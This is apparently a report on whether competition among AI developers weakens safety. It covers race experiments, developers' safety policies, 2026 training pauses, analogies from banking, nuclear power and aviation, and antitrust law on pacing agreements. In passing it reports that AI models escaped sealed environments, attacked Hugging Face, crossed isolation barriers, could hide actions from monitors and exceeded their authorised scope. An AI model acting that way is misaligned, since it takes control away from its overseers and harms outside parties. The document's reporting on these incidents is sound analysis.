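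Only winners and tied players could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment.

Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted in a public registration that players would be more careful when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, but the two groups behaved almost identically. Players' appetite for risk, measured in a separate gambling task, did not predict their choices either.

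The maximum risk may have mattered so little because the prize was so large. In a nine-round race against someone who always plays Safe, a player who also always plays Safe ties and gets 59 points. Playing Unsafe in just one round wins the race and, even at the 90% maximum, brings only a 10% chance of a setback, so the expected payoff rises to about 99. A player needs to be only slightly more reckless than the rival to win, and slight recklessness carries little risk in every treatment. If both players play Unsafe in every round, each can expect about 61 points at the 10% maximum, 27 at 60% and 7 at 90%.

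The finding in the paper's title comes from an exploratory analysis, run after the researchers' predictions had failed. Its clearest result is that players copied each other. Among players who were roughly level with their rival and had just played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played Unsafe. The effect of position is weaker. When both players had just played Safe, each step a player was behind raised their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third (p = 0.048), but this effect was not statistically significant when the regression excluded first-round choices. Among players who had just played Unsafe, the estimates point the other way, with those further ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again, perhaps because habitual risk-takers tend to get ahead.

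The data therefore do not fully support the claim that falling behind drives unsafe development. Even the evidence for copying is uncertain. Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered a type of regression that allows for some pairs being more reckless than others. In that regression, the estimate is less than half as large and narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057). They added the 10% treatment later, and their paper contains contradictory statements about whether players took more or fewer risks in it.

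A more basic limit is that every player in the experiment had a rival, so the results cannot show that people take more risks with a rival than without one. The setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, which leaves out the harm to others that makes a race among real developers a public problem. A game like this can show that the rules of a race are enough to produce a good deal of risky play among people with nothing else at stake, but not how a company with lawyers, regulators and large customers would behave.

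### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), including Fernández Domingos and Han, ran the same game with AI language models as the players. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time, while the rates for the seven models ranged from 17% to 83%. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano had the lowest rate, two Claude models chose Unsafe 22% and 33% of the time, and three of Google's Gemini models did so between 73% and 83% of the time.

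They also ran races with three, four and five players, which bear on whether having more competitors is more dangerous. As the number of players rose, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano chose it 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. Neither model's rate rose or fell steadily. The payoffs also changed with the number of players, so even a steady trend would have been hard to interpret.

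These choices probably do not reflect strategy. When Pham and colleagues tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on its understanding of the game, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but could work out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. In another test, changing only the description of the company's executive, from very cautious to very fond of risk, raised Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. The models were largely acting out the character in the prompt, so the results are very weak evidence of how competition affects the companies that build them.

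### Promises that depend on rivals

Developers' written policies are better evidence, because they record what companies are prepared to do when a rival is less careful. In the first version of its safety policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause whatever its rivals did. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that under this version the company would stop developing and deploying models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next level of danger.

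Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced that promise in February. It describes a collective action problem in which the total risk depends on every developer. If one developer pauses while careless rivals continue, the policy argues, those rivals set the pace and the developer that paused loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to the recommendations unilaterally. Semafor reported that one executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

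The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors, including two promises to delay. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, but only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good. Neither promise applies when competitors are close and one of them is careless. This may be the usual situation, since by Amodei's own account the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

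Anthropic's withdrawal of a safety commitment is the most direct evidence that competition weakens safety, because a developer known for caution gave its rivals' behaviour as the reason. But its argument concerns total risk, not lost sales. If pausing alone would make the world less safe, then dropping the pledge does not reduce safety. That reasoning also suits a company that wants to continue development, and outsiders cannot easily tell the two motives apart. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, and it kept its existing protections and added regular public risk reports. It gave up a promise about the future, which is a smaller change than removing a safeguard already in use.

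OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) similarly allowed the company to lower its requirements for a dangerous capability if it rigorously confirmed that another developer had released a system with that capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would also have to judge that doing so did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and stay more protective than the other developer.

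A reasonable argument for such a clause is that strict safeguards on OpenAI's model prevent less harm if a terrorist can already get the same help from a rival's unguarded model. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause soon after its publication. The criticism has some force, because OpenAI itself would judge whether the overall risk had grown. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival also ties the minimum to the least careful developer, so a company could weaken its safeguards a great deal and still comply. However, the clause only permitted OpenAI to lower its safeguards, and does not show that OpenAI ever lowered one because of it.

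There is less evidence about actual testing. The Decoder mentioned reports in 2025 that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since releasing GPT-4. Competition could explain the shorter reviews, but so could better automated tests.

### Pauses in the middle of a race

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their work in 2026 while rivals were close behind, which counts against any simple claim that competition weakens safety. On 18 August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety work after an unreleased model escaped from the sealed environment meant to contain it. The pause lasted two weeks and applied to training that prepared its latest models for release, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI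 is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company's new monitoring had a computing overhead of about 20%. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI paused training again in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. This time it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and they succeeded. According to the company's account, quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents moved between systems, reached the live internet and communicated across barriers meant to isolate them. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws, and it resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after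 the pause began.

Outsiders have confirmed only part of this. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), METR and Redwood Research announced on 22 October that an earlier pilot review had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

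The most expensive act of restraint was probably OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put on sale in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. In November, OpenAI confirmed in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had held the model back and acknowledged that its safety requirements slow its releases.

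In the plain prisoner's dilemma, no developer would take any of these precautions, because each does better by rushing whatever its rival does. In models where developers choose how much safety to provide, they take some precautions even in a race, but fewer than they would all prefer. These models are harder to refute, because the pauses would contradict them only if they had lasted as long as they would have without rivals, and nobody can observe how long that would have been.

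The known facts about the pauses fit a mixture of caution and competitive pressure. An eleven-day pause is short compared with a gap of a few months between companies. Both of OpenAI's pauses came after a model had escaped, whereas the race models mainly concern precautions taken before anything goes wrong. An escape also exposes the company to lawsuits, investigations and lost customers, so a purely selfish developer might have paused too. By the end of November OpenAI was asking for shared limits, under which every developer would have to prove its safeguards before passing each new level of capability. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026) reports that one aim was to keep cautious companies from being put at a commercial disadvantage. OpenAI would have had little reason to ask for that if it expected no penalty for caution.

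### Banks, reactors and airlines

Older industries have longer records than AI, but the evidence from them conflicts. The best-known evidence that competition encourages risk comes from banking. *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (1990), by the economist Michael Keeley, argues that increased competition helped cause the many American bank failures of the 1980s. When the law restricts competition, a bank licence is valuable, and the owners lose it if the bank fails. As states and regulators let in more competitors, licences lost value and owners had less to lose by taking risks. Deposit insurance made this worse, because insured depositors had no reason to leave a risky bank.

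Keeley tested whether competition weakens safety, using 85 large bank holding companies between 1970 and 1986. He measured a bank's market power by the ratio of its market value to its book value. Banks with more market power held more capital against losses. They also paid lower interest on large uninsured deposits, which suggests that those depositors thought the banks were safer.

Boyd and De Nicoló (2005), in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, showed that competition can make banks safer when borrowers choose how much risk to take. Their paper is theoretical, but an example with invented numbers illustrates the argument. A borrower can put a loan of 100 into a project that returns 120 for certain, or into one that returns 130 half the time and nothing otherwise. At 5% interest, the certain project leaves the borrower 15 and the gamble leaves 12.5 on average. At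 12%, the figures are 8 and 9, so the borrower gambles. Banks with little competition charge more interest, so they may end up with riskier borrowers.

*Does Competition Reduce the Risk of Bank Failure?* (Martinez-Miera and Repullo, 2010) added that lower interest rates reduce the income that banks use to cover bad loans. In their model, as the number of banks grows, the risk of failure can fall and then rise. The banking literature therefore does not support a general rule that having fewer firms is safer.

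Nuclear power gives a more hopeful result. Many American states opened electricity generation to competition, and between 1999 and 2007 utilities with regulated prices sold 48 of the country's 103 reactors to companies that sold power at market prices. Some officials feared that the new owners would save money on safety. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compares the change in safety at these reactors with the change over the same period at reactors that utilities kept, which removes the effect of anything that altered safety at all plants alike. The measures included unplanned events that could lead to an accident, fires, serious rule violations and workers' exposure to radiation. Safety did not get worse at the reactors that changed hands, and on some measures it improved.

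A likely reason is that a reactor earns nothing while shut down, and many faults that threaten safety also cause shutdowns. A regulated utility could often pass the cost of an idle reactor to its customers, while a company selling at market prices lost the income. But Hausman's measures cover minor problems, not meltdowns, which are too rare to compare. A federal regulator also inspected every plant under the same rules. The buyers were mostly large companies running many reactors, so experience and scale may explain some of the improvement.

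In aviation, the evidence concerns profits more than competition. Nancy Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied accidents and less serious incidents at 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. Lower profits were associated with higher rates of both, especially at smaller airlines. If competition reduces an airline's profits, it may weaken safety indirectly. Yet accident rates kept falling after Congress deregulated fares and routes in 1978, while federal safety rules stayed in force. In AI, a financially weak developer may deserve more attention than many financially healthy ones.

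The conflicting results make more sense once the industries' incentives stand side by side.

| Industry | Who bears the loss | Whether buyers can see safety | What an accident does to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | Shareholders first, then the deposit insurer | Insured depositors have no reason to look; uninsured ones do | Failure wipes out the owners, who mind less if the bank is worth little |
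| Nuclear power | The owner loses the plant; the public bears harm above a legal limit on liability | No, because electricity is the same from any plant | Even a minor fault can stop sales, and a major one can destroy the plant |
| Airlines | Passengers, crew, insurers and the airline | They see crashes but not maintenance | A large airline usually survives; a weak one may not |
| Frontier AI | The developer and its customers for ordinary faults; mostly outsiders in a catastrophe | They notice everyday errors but not rare dangers | Developers have survived every incident so far |

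Competition harms safety least when a firm quickly loses money through its own carelessness, as a reactor's owner does when the reactor sits idle, and most when someone else covers the loss and the firm has little value left to protect. Unlike the failing banks Keeley studied, frontier developers are worth a great deal, so their owners have much to lose. A price war that destroyed their profits would weaken this incentive to be careful. In a catastrophe, however, most of the loss would fall on people with no stake in the company, which makes AI more like banking than the everyday operation of a reactor.

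### Whether customers and courts reward care

Some people argue that competition makes products safer, because customers can leave a careless company and because accidents damage its reputation and lead to lawsuits. This is plausible for ordinary faults. A business that gives an AI agent access to its files doesn't want one that ignores its instructions, so OpenAI had both a commercial reason and a safety reason to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra. That business can also switch to another developer if there are several, which it couldn't do under a monopoly.

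The argument that markets reward safety is weaker for rare disasters and for harm to people who never bought the product. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and no choice by OpenAI's customers would have protected Hugging Face. Even in aviation, where a crash kills customers and makes the news, the market penalty for an accident is small. Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988), in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, found that an airline's shareholders lost money after a serious accident, but much less than the accident cost society. Accidents hardly affected bookings before deregulation and may have had a slightly larger effect after it. Competition may therefore have given passengers more power to punish an unsafe airline, but not enough to replace regulation.

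Customers will also have trouble judging the precautions that matter most. Monitoring with a 20% computing overhead raises a developer's costs every day, while its main benefit is preventing a disaster. Customers who cannot tell good monitoring from bad will not pay extra for it, and a developer that skips it can charge less.

Liability could cover harm to outsiders, and Choi and colleagues recommend it as the first remedy for premature releases. It works best when the damage is smaller than the company's wealth and a court can trace the cause. A large enough catastrophe would bankrupt the developer before it had paid for all the damage, so the threat of a lawsuit cannot make it weigh the full loss in advance. AI developers have no shared fund to cover the rest. American nuclear law deals with part of this problem by making all reactor owners contribute when one owner's accident costs more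 than that owner's insurance covers, which gives each owner a financial reason to care how the others run their plants.

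## Agreements among rival developers and the limits set by antitrust law

A pacing agreement is attractive because rival developers can all slow down together without any of them falling behind. But American antitrust law is strictest about agreements among competitors to raise prices or produce less, and a promise to develop more slowly looks a lot like a promise to produce less.

### What the developers would promise

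*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) sets out one of the most detailed designs for an agreement among rival developers. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and compete as usual until a model fails. Its developer then pauses work on it and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models. The developers study the capability and look for ways to contain it, and they resume work only when the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

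Other designs limit speed all the time, though each limit leaves signatories some way to cheat. According to Holland & Knight, Amodei suggested limiting the computing power used in training, the structure of training runs, and the use of AI to improve AI. The firm also describes checkpoints, under which a model that reaches a set capability, such as breaking into software at a certain success rate, must pass specified safety tests before its developer may continue.

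| What the agreement limits | How rivals could check | How a signatory could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training | Chip counts, electricity use, data-centre logs | Find a training method that needs less computing power |
| Use of AI to improve AI | Inspectors who can read the company's internal records | Label the work as product or safety research |
| Work on a model that reaches a checkpoint | Outside testers with access to unreleased models | Delay the test, or submit a weaker version |
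| Release dates | Anyone can see them | Go on using the better model internally |

Limits on release dates are the easiest to check, but much of the danger arises before a model is released. About 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face incident ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had not released, according to Holland & Knight.

Arms control had a similar problem with verification. The 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water left out underground tests, which other countries could not detect from a distance. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* cites this history to argue against Amodei, who proposes the American-Soviet SALT agreements as a model for a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Satellites could count the missiles that SALT limited, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside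 as one answering users' questions. Amodei concedes that limits on inputs may be "gameable", which helps explain why his plan begins with inspectors inside the companies.

The developers also have to agree on how a pause ends. In an essay quoted in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026), Anthropic wrote that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". Choosing the adjudicator may be the hardest part, because each developer would like a lenient judge for its own models and a strict one for everyone else's. Anthropic also wanted several well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions.

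### Why the agreement depends on inspection

The example of developers A and B shows how much an agreement depends on catching cheating quickly. Each got 3 when both were careful and 2 when both were hasty, and a hasty developer with a careful rival got 4. Suppose they play one round for each generation of models. Each promises to be careful until it catches the other being hasty, after which both are hasty permanently.

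Let *δ* be the weight a developer gives to the next round compared with the present one, including the chance that the contest is still open by then. Let *k* be the number of rounds a cheat enjoys before its rival reacts. A developer that keeps the agreement gets 3 in every round. A cheat gets 4 for *k* rounds and 2 from then on, which is worth 4 − 2*δ*^*k* per round on average when later rounds count for less. Keeping the agreement is at least as good when

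*δ*^*k* ≥ ½.

The agreement survives a delay of up to six rounds when *δ* is 0.9, but only one round when *δ* is 0.7. If *δ* is below 0.5, even a rival that reacts in the next round cannot deter cheating. A developer that thinks the next model may settle the race has a low *δ*, so inspection has to be fastest when the stakes are highest. Fudenberg and Koh reached a similar result for firms that can change speed at any moment.

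Inspectors can also make mistakes, and under the harsh threat in this example, a single false accusation would end the agreement forever. Real developers would probably want milder penalties and a way to settle disputes. An honest company may also breach the agreement without knowing it, just as OpenAI did not know at first that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face.

Appeals to laboratories have a discouraging record when nobody verifies compliance. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter asking all laboratories to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no laboratory paused. Felstead argues that this was because each laboratory doubted that the others would follow.

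In *An easy coordination problem?*, Grace (2026) takes a more hopeful view, asking what exactly the difficulty is when four of the people supposedly trapped in the race say that AI poses a huge and imminent risk to humanity. If they mean it, their situation may resemble the stag hunt, and a few people can talk to each other more easily than a few hundred. But they would still need proof that the others had slowed down, and their lawyers would have to allow them to talk before they could arrange it.

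### The employees' letter and Amodei's essay

The phrase "pacing the frontier" comes from a public letter by employees of the AI companies. In July 2026 more than 1,300 of them called on the American government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination, according to the think tank IFP. A copy of the list of signatories made on 28 July, in akrolsmir (2026), *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. The letter is good evidence that many people inside the companies want the option of slowing down. But the signatories addressed their request to the government, so it raises none of the legal problems of a deal among companies.

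In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) proposes pacing for the companies as well. Pacing means taking enough time to make models safe and having outside evaluators confirm that the work is done; he insists that it does not mean halting training. He gives two reasons for acting now. AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI has made progress much faster since the summer, and he fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He offers no calculation for this estimate.

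He also answers the old objection that nobody would know how to use the extra time gained by slowing down. He thinks the objection was right in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out attacks, so studying them revealed little about the dangers of stronger ones. Current models show what can go wrong, and he believes an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk.

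The plan has three steps:

- Every frontier company admits outside evaluators with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for others.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress".
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

The second step is a pacing agreement. Amodei writes that some useful forms of it "are legally challenging, and will require government support", and Holland & Knight quote a footnote in which he specifies "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions". PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes the request as a narrow waiver that would let companies develop safety standards together. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, describes a much broader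 waiver that would let them discuss joint limits on the pace of development. The essay's second step includes both.

Even in September, Amodei thought the most effective method would be regulation of all American frontier companies, not an agreement, because regulation also covers companies that refuse to cooperate. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, a hostile article in The American Conservative, quotes him on this.

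### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. A court deciding whether a pacing arrangement violates it would first ask whether the companies had made an agreement. A company that slows down on its own has not made one, even if it hopes that others will follow. But a court can infer an unsigned agreement from what the companies said to each other and what they did next.

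OpenAI's old pledge to stop competing with a rival that was close to building AGI, and to start assisting it, illustrates the difference between a company's own decision and an agreement. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, notes that the promise to stop competing might count as a decision by OpenAI alone. Assisting the rival would involve an agreement between the two companies, because the rival would have to accept the help.

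If there is an agreement, courts then classify it. A few kinds, including agreements to fix prices, rig bids, divide up markets or restrict output, are illegal *per se*, which means that courts condemn them without hearing any justification. The Justice Department can prosecute such agreements as crimes, and executives face up to ten years in prison.

For most other agreements, courts use the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition in some market. The defendants can then show that it also has benefits for competition, such as a better product. If they do, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the defendants could have achieved the same benefits with less harm.

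A pacing agreement would run a serious risk of being held illegal *per se*. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court wrote that courts ordinarily condemn limits on output outright. It made an exception for the NCAA's limits on televised college football, judging them under the rule of reason because rival teams must agree on some things to hold a season, but the NCAA still lost. AI developers would struggle to claim that exception, since each of them can build models without the others.

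The developers' best argument is that a slowdown prevents disasters, and the Supreme Court rejected a similar one in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred engineers from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to poor, careless work and endanger the public. The Court called this "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition is good for the public, so an industry could not defend a restraint by arguing that competition was bad for its customers or anyone else.

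The Court ruled similarly in later cases. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers who defended poor people in Washington had stopped taking new cases until the city raised their fees. The Court held their boycott illegal *per se*, although better pay might well have produced better defences. In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), it again held that social aims did not entitle a restraint to special treatment.

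Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient toward a monitored pause that begins only after a failed test. The dangers of AI could be catastrophic, and they fall largely on people who have no dealings with the developers. This hazard externality is the best economic reason for a pacing agreement. But the Supreme Court has already rejected a similar argument from the engineers' society, which also cited the danger to outsiders, such as people who might be in a building when it collapsed.

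A defence based on benefits to customers is more likely to succeed. If buyers cannot judge hidden dangers, a trustworthy safety standard may make them more willing to buy, which benefits competition itself. This argument works well for a shared test but is much harder to make for an agreement meant to delay better products.

### Threat data, a testing standard and a slowdown

Sharing information about threats is the safest of the three main forms of cooperation. Developers already do it through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In 2025 its members agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. If one developer finds a phrase that bypasses models' safeguards and warns the others, they can all fix the weakness and still compete as hard as before.

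The antitrust risk rises when a warning reveals business plans. A developer might report that its next model can design dangerous viruses, so it is postponing the release from March to June. The model's capability is safety information, but from the new release date rivals could work out how long they can wait before releasing their own models. A sensible protocol would share the capability and leave out the release schedule, though a warning about an unreleased model always reveals something about its developer's progress.

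A group that shares information can also harm the companies it leaves out. AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel* cites an argument that Project Glasswing, Anthropic's consortium for finding weaknesses in critical infrastructure, might violate Section 1. Members exchange sensitive technical information and get access to a powerful model that other companies cannot use.

Courts would normally judge a joint testing standard under the rule of reason. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only those already released. Felstead suggests that they may have avoided testing unreleased models because they feared regulators. A common standard could go further and give customers results they can compare.

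Companies may write a safety standard to suit themselves. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring wanted to keep plastic pipe out of an influential fire-safety code. They recruited about 230 people to attend the annual meeting of the association that published the code and vote against plastic pipe, which lost by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court held that the companies could be liable under antitrust law, even though the argument over the pipe had been about safety. The standards body that AI developers are planning would need voting rules that prevent companies from packing a meeting in this way.

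How companies use the standard also matters. Developers that run the same test still compete if each decides for itself what to do about the result, but if they all promise to withhold any model that fails, the standard becomes a limit on output.

An agreed slowdown is the form of coordination that carries the most legal risk, though the risk depends partly on its design. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions. In the mildest, each developer pauses voluntarily under public pressure, which Felstead considers fairly safe because nobody has agreed to anything. In the second, developers promise each other to pause, and Felstead sees a serious risk that a court would find the promise illegal *per se*. In the third, each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who tests the models and orders the pauses. This is easier to defend, but one company's failed test still stops another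 company's work, and courts have found conspiracies where competitors dealt only with a shared intermediary, as in the e-book pricing case Apple lost in 2015. In the fourth, the law requires the pause.

An agreement to slow AI development lasts only if the developers commit to it, notify each other, submit to inspection and face penalties for cheating. Felstead points out that these features also prove to a court that the agreement existed and what its terms were. A vague understanding would be harder for a plaintiff to prove, but much easier for a signatory to break.

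### Existing protections and their gaps

American law already protects some cooperation between competitors, and most of that protection stops short of a slowdown.

| Protection | What it offers | Why it does not cover a slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | The rule of reason, and lower damages, for joint research | It excludes agreements that restrict output |
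| Business review letter | The Justice Department says whether it intends to challenge a plan | It does not bind states or private plaintiffs |
| Cybersecurity policy statement (2014) | Assurance that sharing technical threat data is unlikely to be a problem | It does not address the pace of development |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act (2015) | A true exemption for sharing threat indicators and defences | It covers only information shared for cybersecurity |
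| Guidelines on collaborations among competitors | "Safety zones" for low-risk collaborations | The agencies withdrew them in December 2024 |

The research act would help joint safety work by limiting the damages partners could owe in private antitrust suits. Someone who wins such a suit normally collects three times the actual loss, but partners who notify the government of their joint venture in time owe only the actual loss. This protection does not cover agreements that restrict the members' other research, unless they need the restriction to protect confidential information. The act could therefore protect four developers who set up a joint laboratory to study how models deceive people, but it would not cover a side agreement that each would do less capability research of its own.

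Felstead proposes that Congress amend the act to allow limits on output if they demonstrably reduce a specific danger. The limits would be temporary and public, and someone outside the companies would review them. He also suggests extending the 2015 cybersecurity exemption to AI dangers. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed an information-sharing provision. Like the exemption, it covers what developers may tell one another, not how fast they may develop AI.

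Reviving the withdrawn guidelines would be of limited help. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which share antitrust enforcement, issued them in 2000. One safety zone covered collaborations with no more than 20% of the market. Another covered joint research if at least three other independent efforts could do similar work. An agreement among all the leading AI developers would fail both tests because it included all of them. Neither zone covered agreements that were illegal *per se*.

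In 2026 the two agencies opened an inquiry into new guidelines. AI Central reports that the comment period closed in May and that the agencies had not published a replacement at the time of writing. The International Center for Law & Economics submitted a proposal for a safe harbour covering research collaborations with up to 25% of the market, but that limit would also be too low to cover the frontier developers as a group.

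Government mediation, Amodei's alternative to a waiver, gives less protection than it appears to, because an official in the room can stop a discussion of prices but cannot exempt the companies from the Sherman Act. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies that had propped up petrol prices argued that federal officials knew about their programme and had gone along with it. The Supreme Court said this tacit approval gave them no immunity, because Congress had set a formal procedure for approval and the companies had not used it.

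Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets the president approve voluntary agreements among companies to meet threats to national defence, and gives companies that follow the approved plan a defence against antitrust suits. The attorney general must first find that no less anticompetitive agreement would achieve the same purpose. The government used this procedure in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment. It has mostly used the procedure to increase production, and an agreement to slow production would stretch it beyond its usual purpose.

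### The dispute over a waiver

Anthropic wants more certainty than these protections give. OpenAI says its current talks with other developers need no antitrust waiver. These positions are compatible if the current talks are about threats and testing and the waiver would cover limits on speed.

The officials who have replied are mostly sceptical (a legal commentary on Mondaq collects their statements). Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chair, said "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that established companies would be building a barrier against newcomers. Some smaller technology companies share that worry. But Ferguson also voted against withdrawing the old guidelines in 2024, so he does not oppose telling companies in advance what they may do.

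Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, thinks existing law leaves enough room for safety work. He cited the 2014 cybersecurity statement as a precedent and said any frontier laboratory with a concern would get a meeting. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the division under President Biden, agrees that real safety collaboration needs no exemption, because the law does not prohibit it.

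These answers are convincing for shared warnings and joint tests, but they don't settle whether developers may agree to slow down. Likewise, according to the commentary on Mondaq, each company may pace its own models, but a coordinated slowdown raises greater concerns. Kanter rejects the economic argument for pacing when he says that companies don't need to coordinate to make safe products.

Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor at the FTC, wants the government to use existing laws against dangerous or defective products. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, supports her and argues that an industry should not design its own oversight, even if its leaders mean well. Penalties for harm make haste less profitable without requiring competitors to meet. But liability of any kind is weakest against a catastrophe too large for the company to pay for.

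The harshest critics doubt the developers' motives. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, accused the companies of wanting antitrust law suspended "so you can form a cartel", according to Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026). The suspicion is reasonable, because training frontier models is very expensive and developers might profit from a joint slowdown even if AI were perfectly safe. American carmakers once faced a similar accusation. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the largest of them for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution-control equipment. They had presented their cooperation as a joint effort against smog, and they settled without admitting guilt.

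But the same suspicion applies to every safety agreement among competitors, including useful ones, so it cannot settle whether this one should go ahead. The terms of an agreement are better evidence. A slowdown would be of little use to a cartel if it began only after an independent test, ended on a fixed date and left prices and customers alone. Sacks's description would fit an agreement that had no end date and let its members decide for themselves when the danger had passed.

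Antitrust specialists outside government mostly favour guidance over an exemption. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published replies from a politically varied panel of experts. The most common view was that Congress should not create an exemption, but that the agencies should explain what they will allow, for instance by replying quickly to requests for business review letters. One expert wanted the government to regulate AI directly, arguing that the developers had shown they lacked the right incentives. Another warned that agencies lack the authority and expertise to weigh safety against lost competition, and thought that *Professional Engineers* might forbid them to do so. Only one was quoted as open to a formal exemption. The Chamber did not name the experts or say how many replied, so the replies are more useful for their arguments than as a measure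 of expert opinion.

Guidance suits agreements on threat data and testing well, since it would remove most of the legal doubt with few drawbacks. It would do less for a slowdown. An agency can promise not to sue, but according to the commentary on Mondaq, courts would treat its guidance as persuasive but not binding in private suits and in cases brought by states.

### Private suits and European law

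On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay appeared, subscribers filed the class action that accuses the four leading American developers of coordinating to slow down.

Their main difficulty is likely to be proving an agreement. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), a complaint has to contain facts that plausibly suggest an agreement, and similar behaviour by competitors is not enough. The public record contains some suggestive facts. Miller reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed versions of Amodei's proposal within hours. But they could endorse a proposal without carrying it out, and Altman firmly committed only to admitting evaluators, not to slowing down. OpenAI's August pause began before the essay, after one of its models had escaped.

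The companies can also legally lobby together for regulation. Since *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), the Supreme Court has held that competitors do not violate the Sherman Act by jointly asking the government for a law, even one that would hurt their rivals. That protection would not cover a private agreement to slow AI development while they lobbied.

Amodei's request for a waiver could help either side in the suit. Townhall takes it as a sign that he knew such talks would otherwise break the law. But people usually ask permission before acting, so the request is also evidence that the companies had not yet made a deal. The suit may discourage cooperation even if it fails. Felstead argues that a company's chief lawyer worries less about winning than about years of litigation, triple damages and state attorneys general, who can sue regardless of what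 Washington decides.

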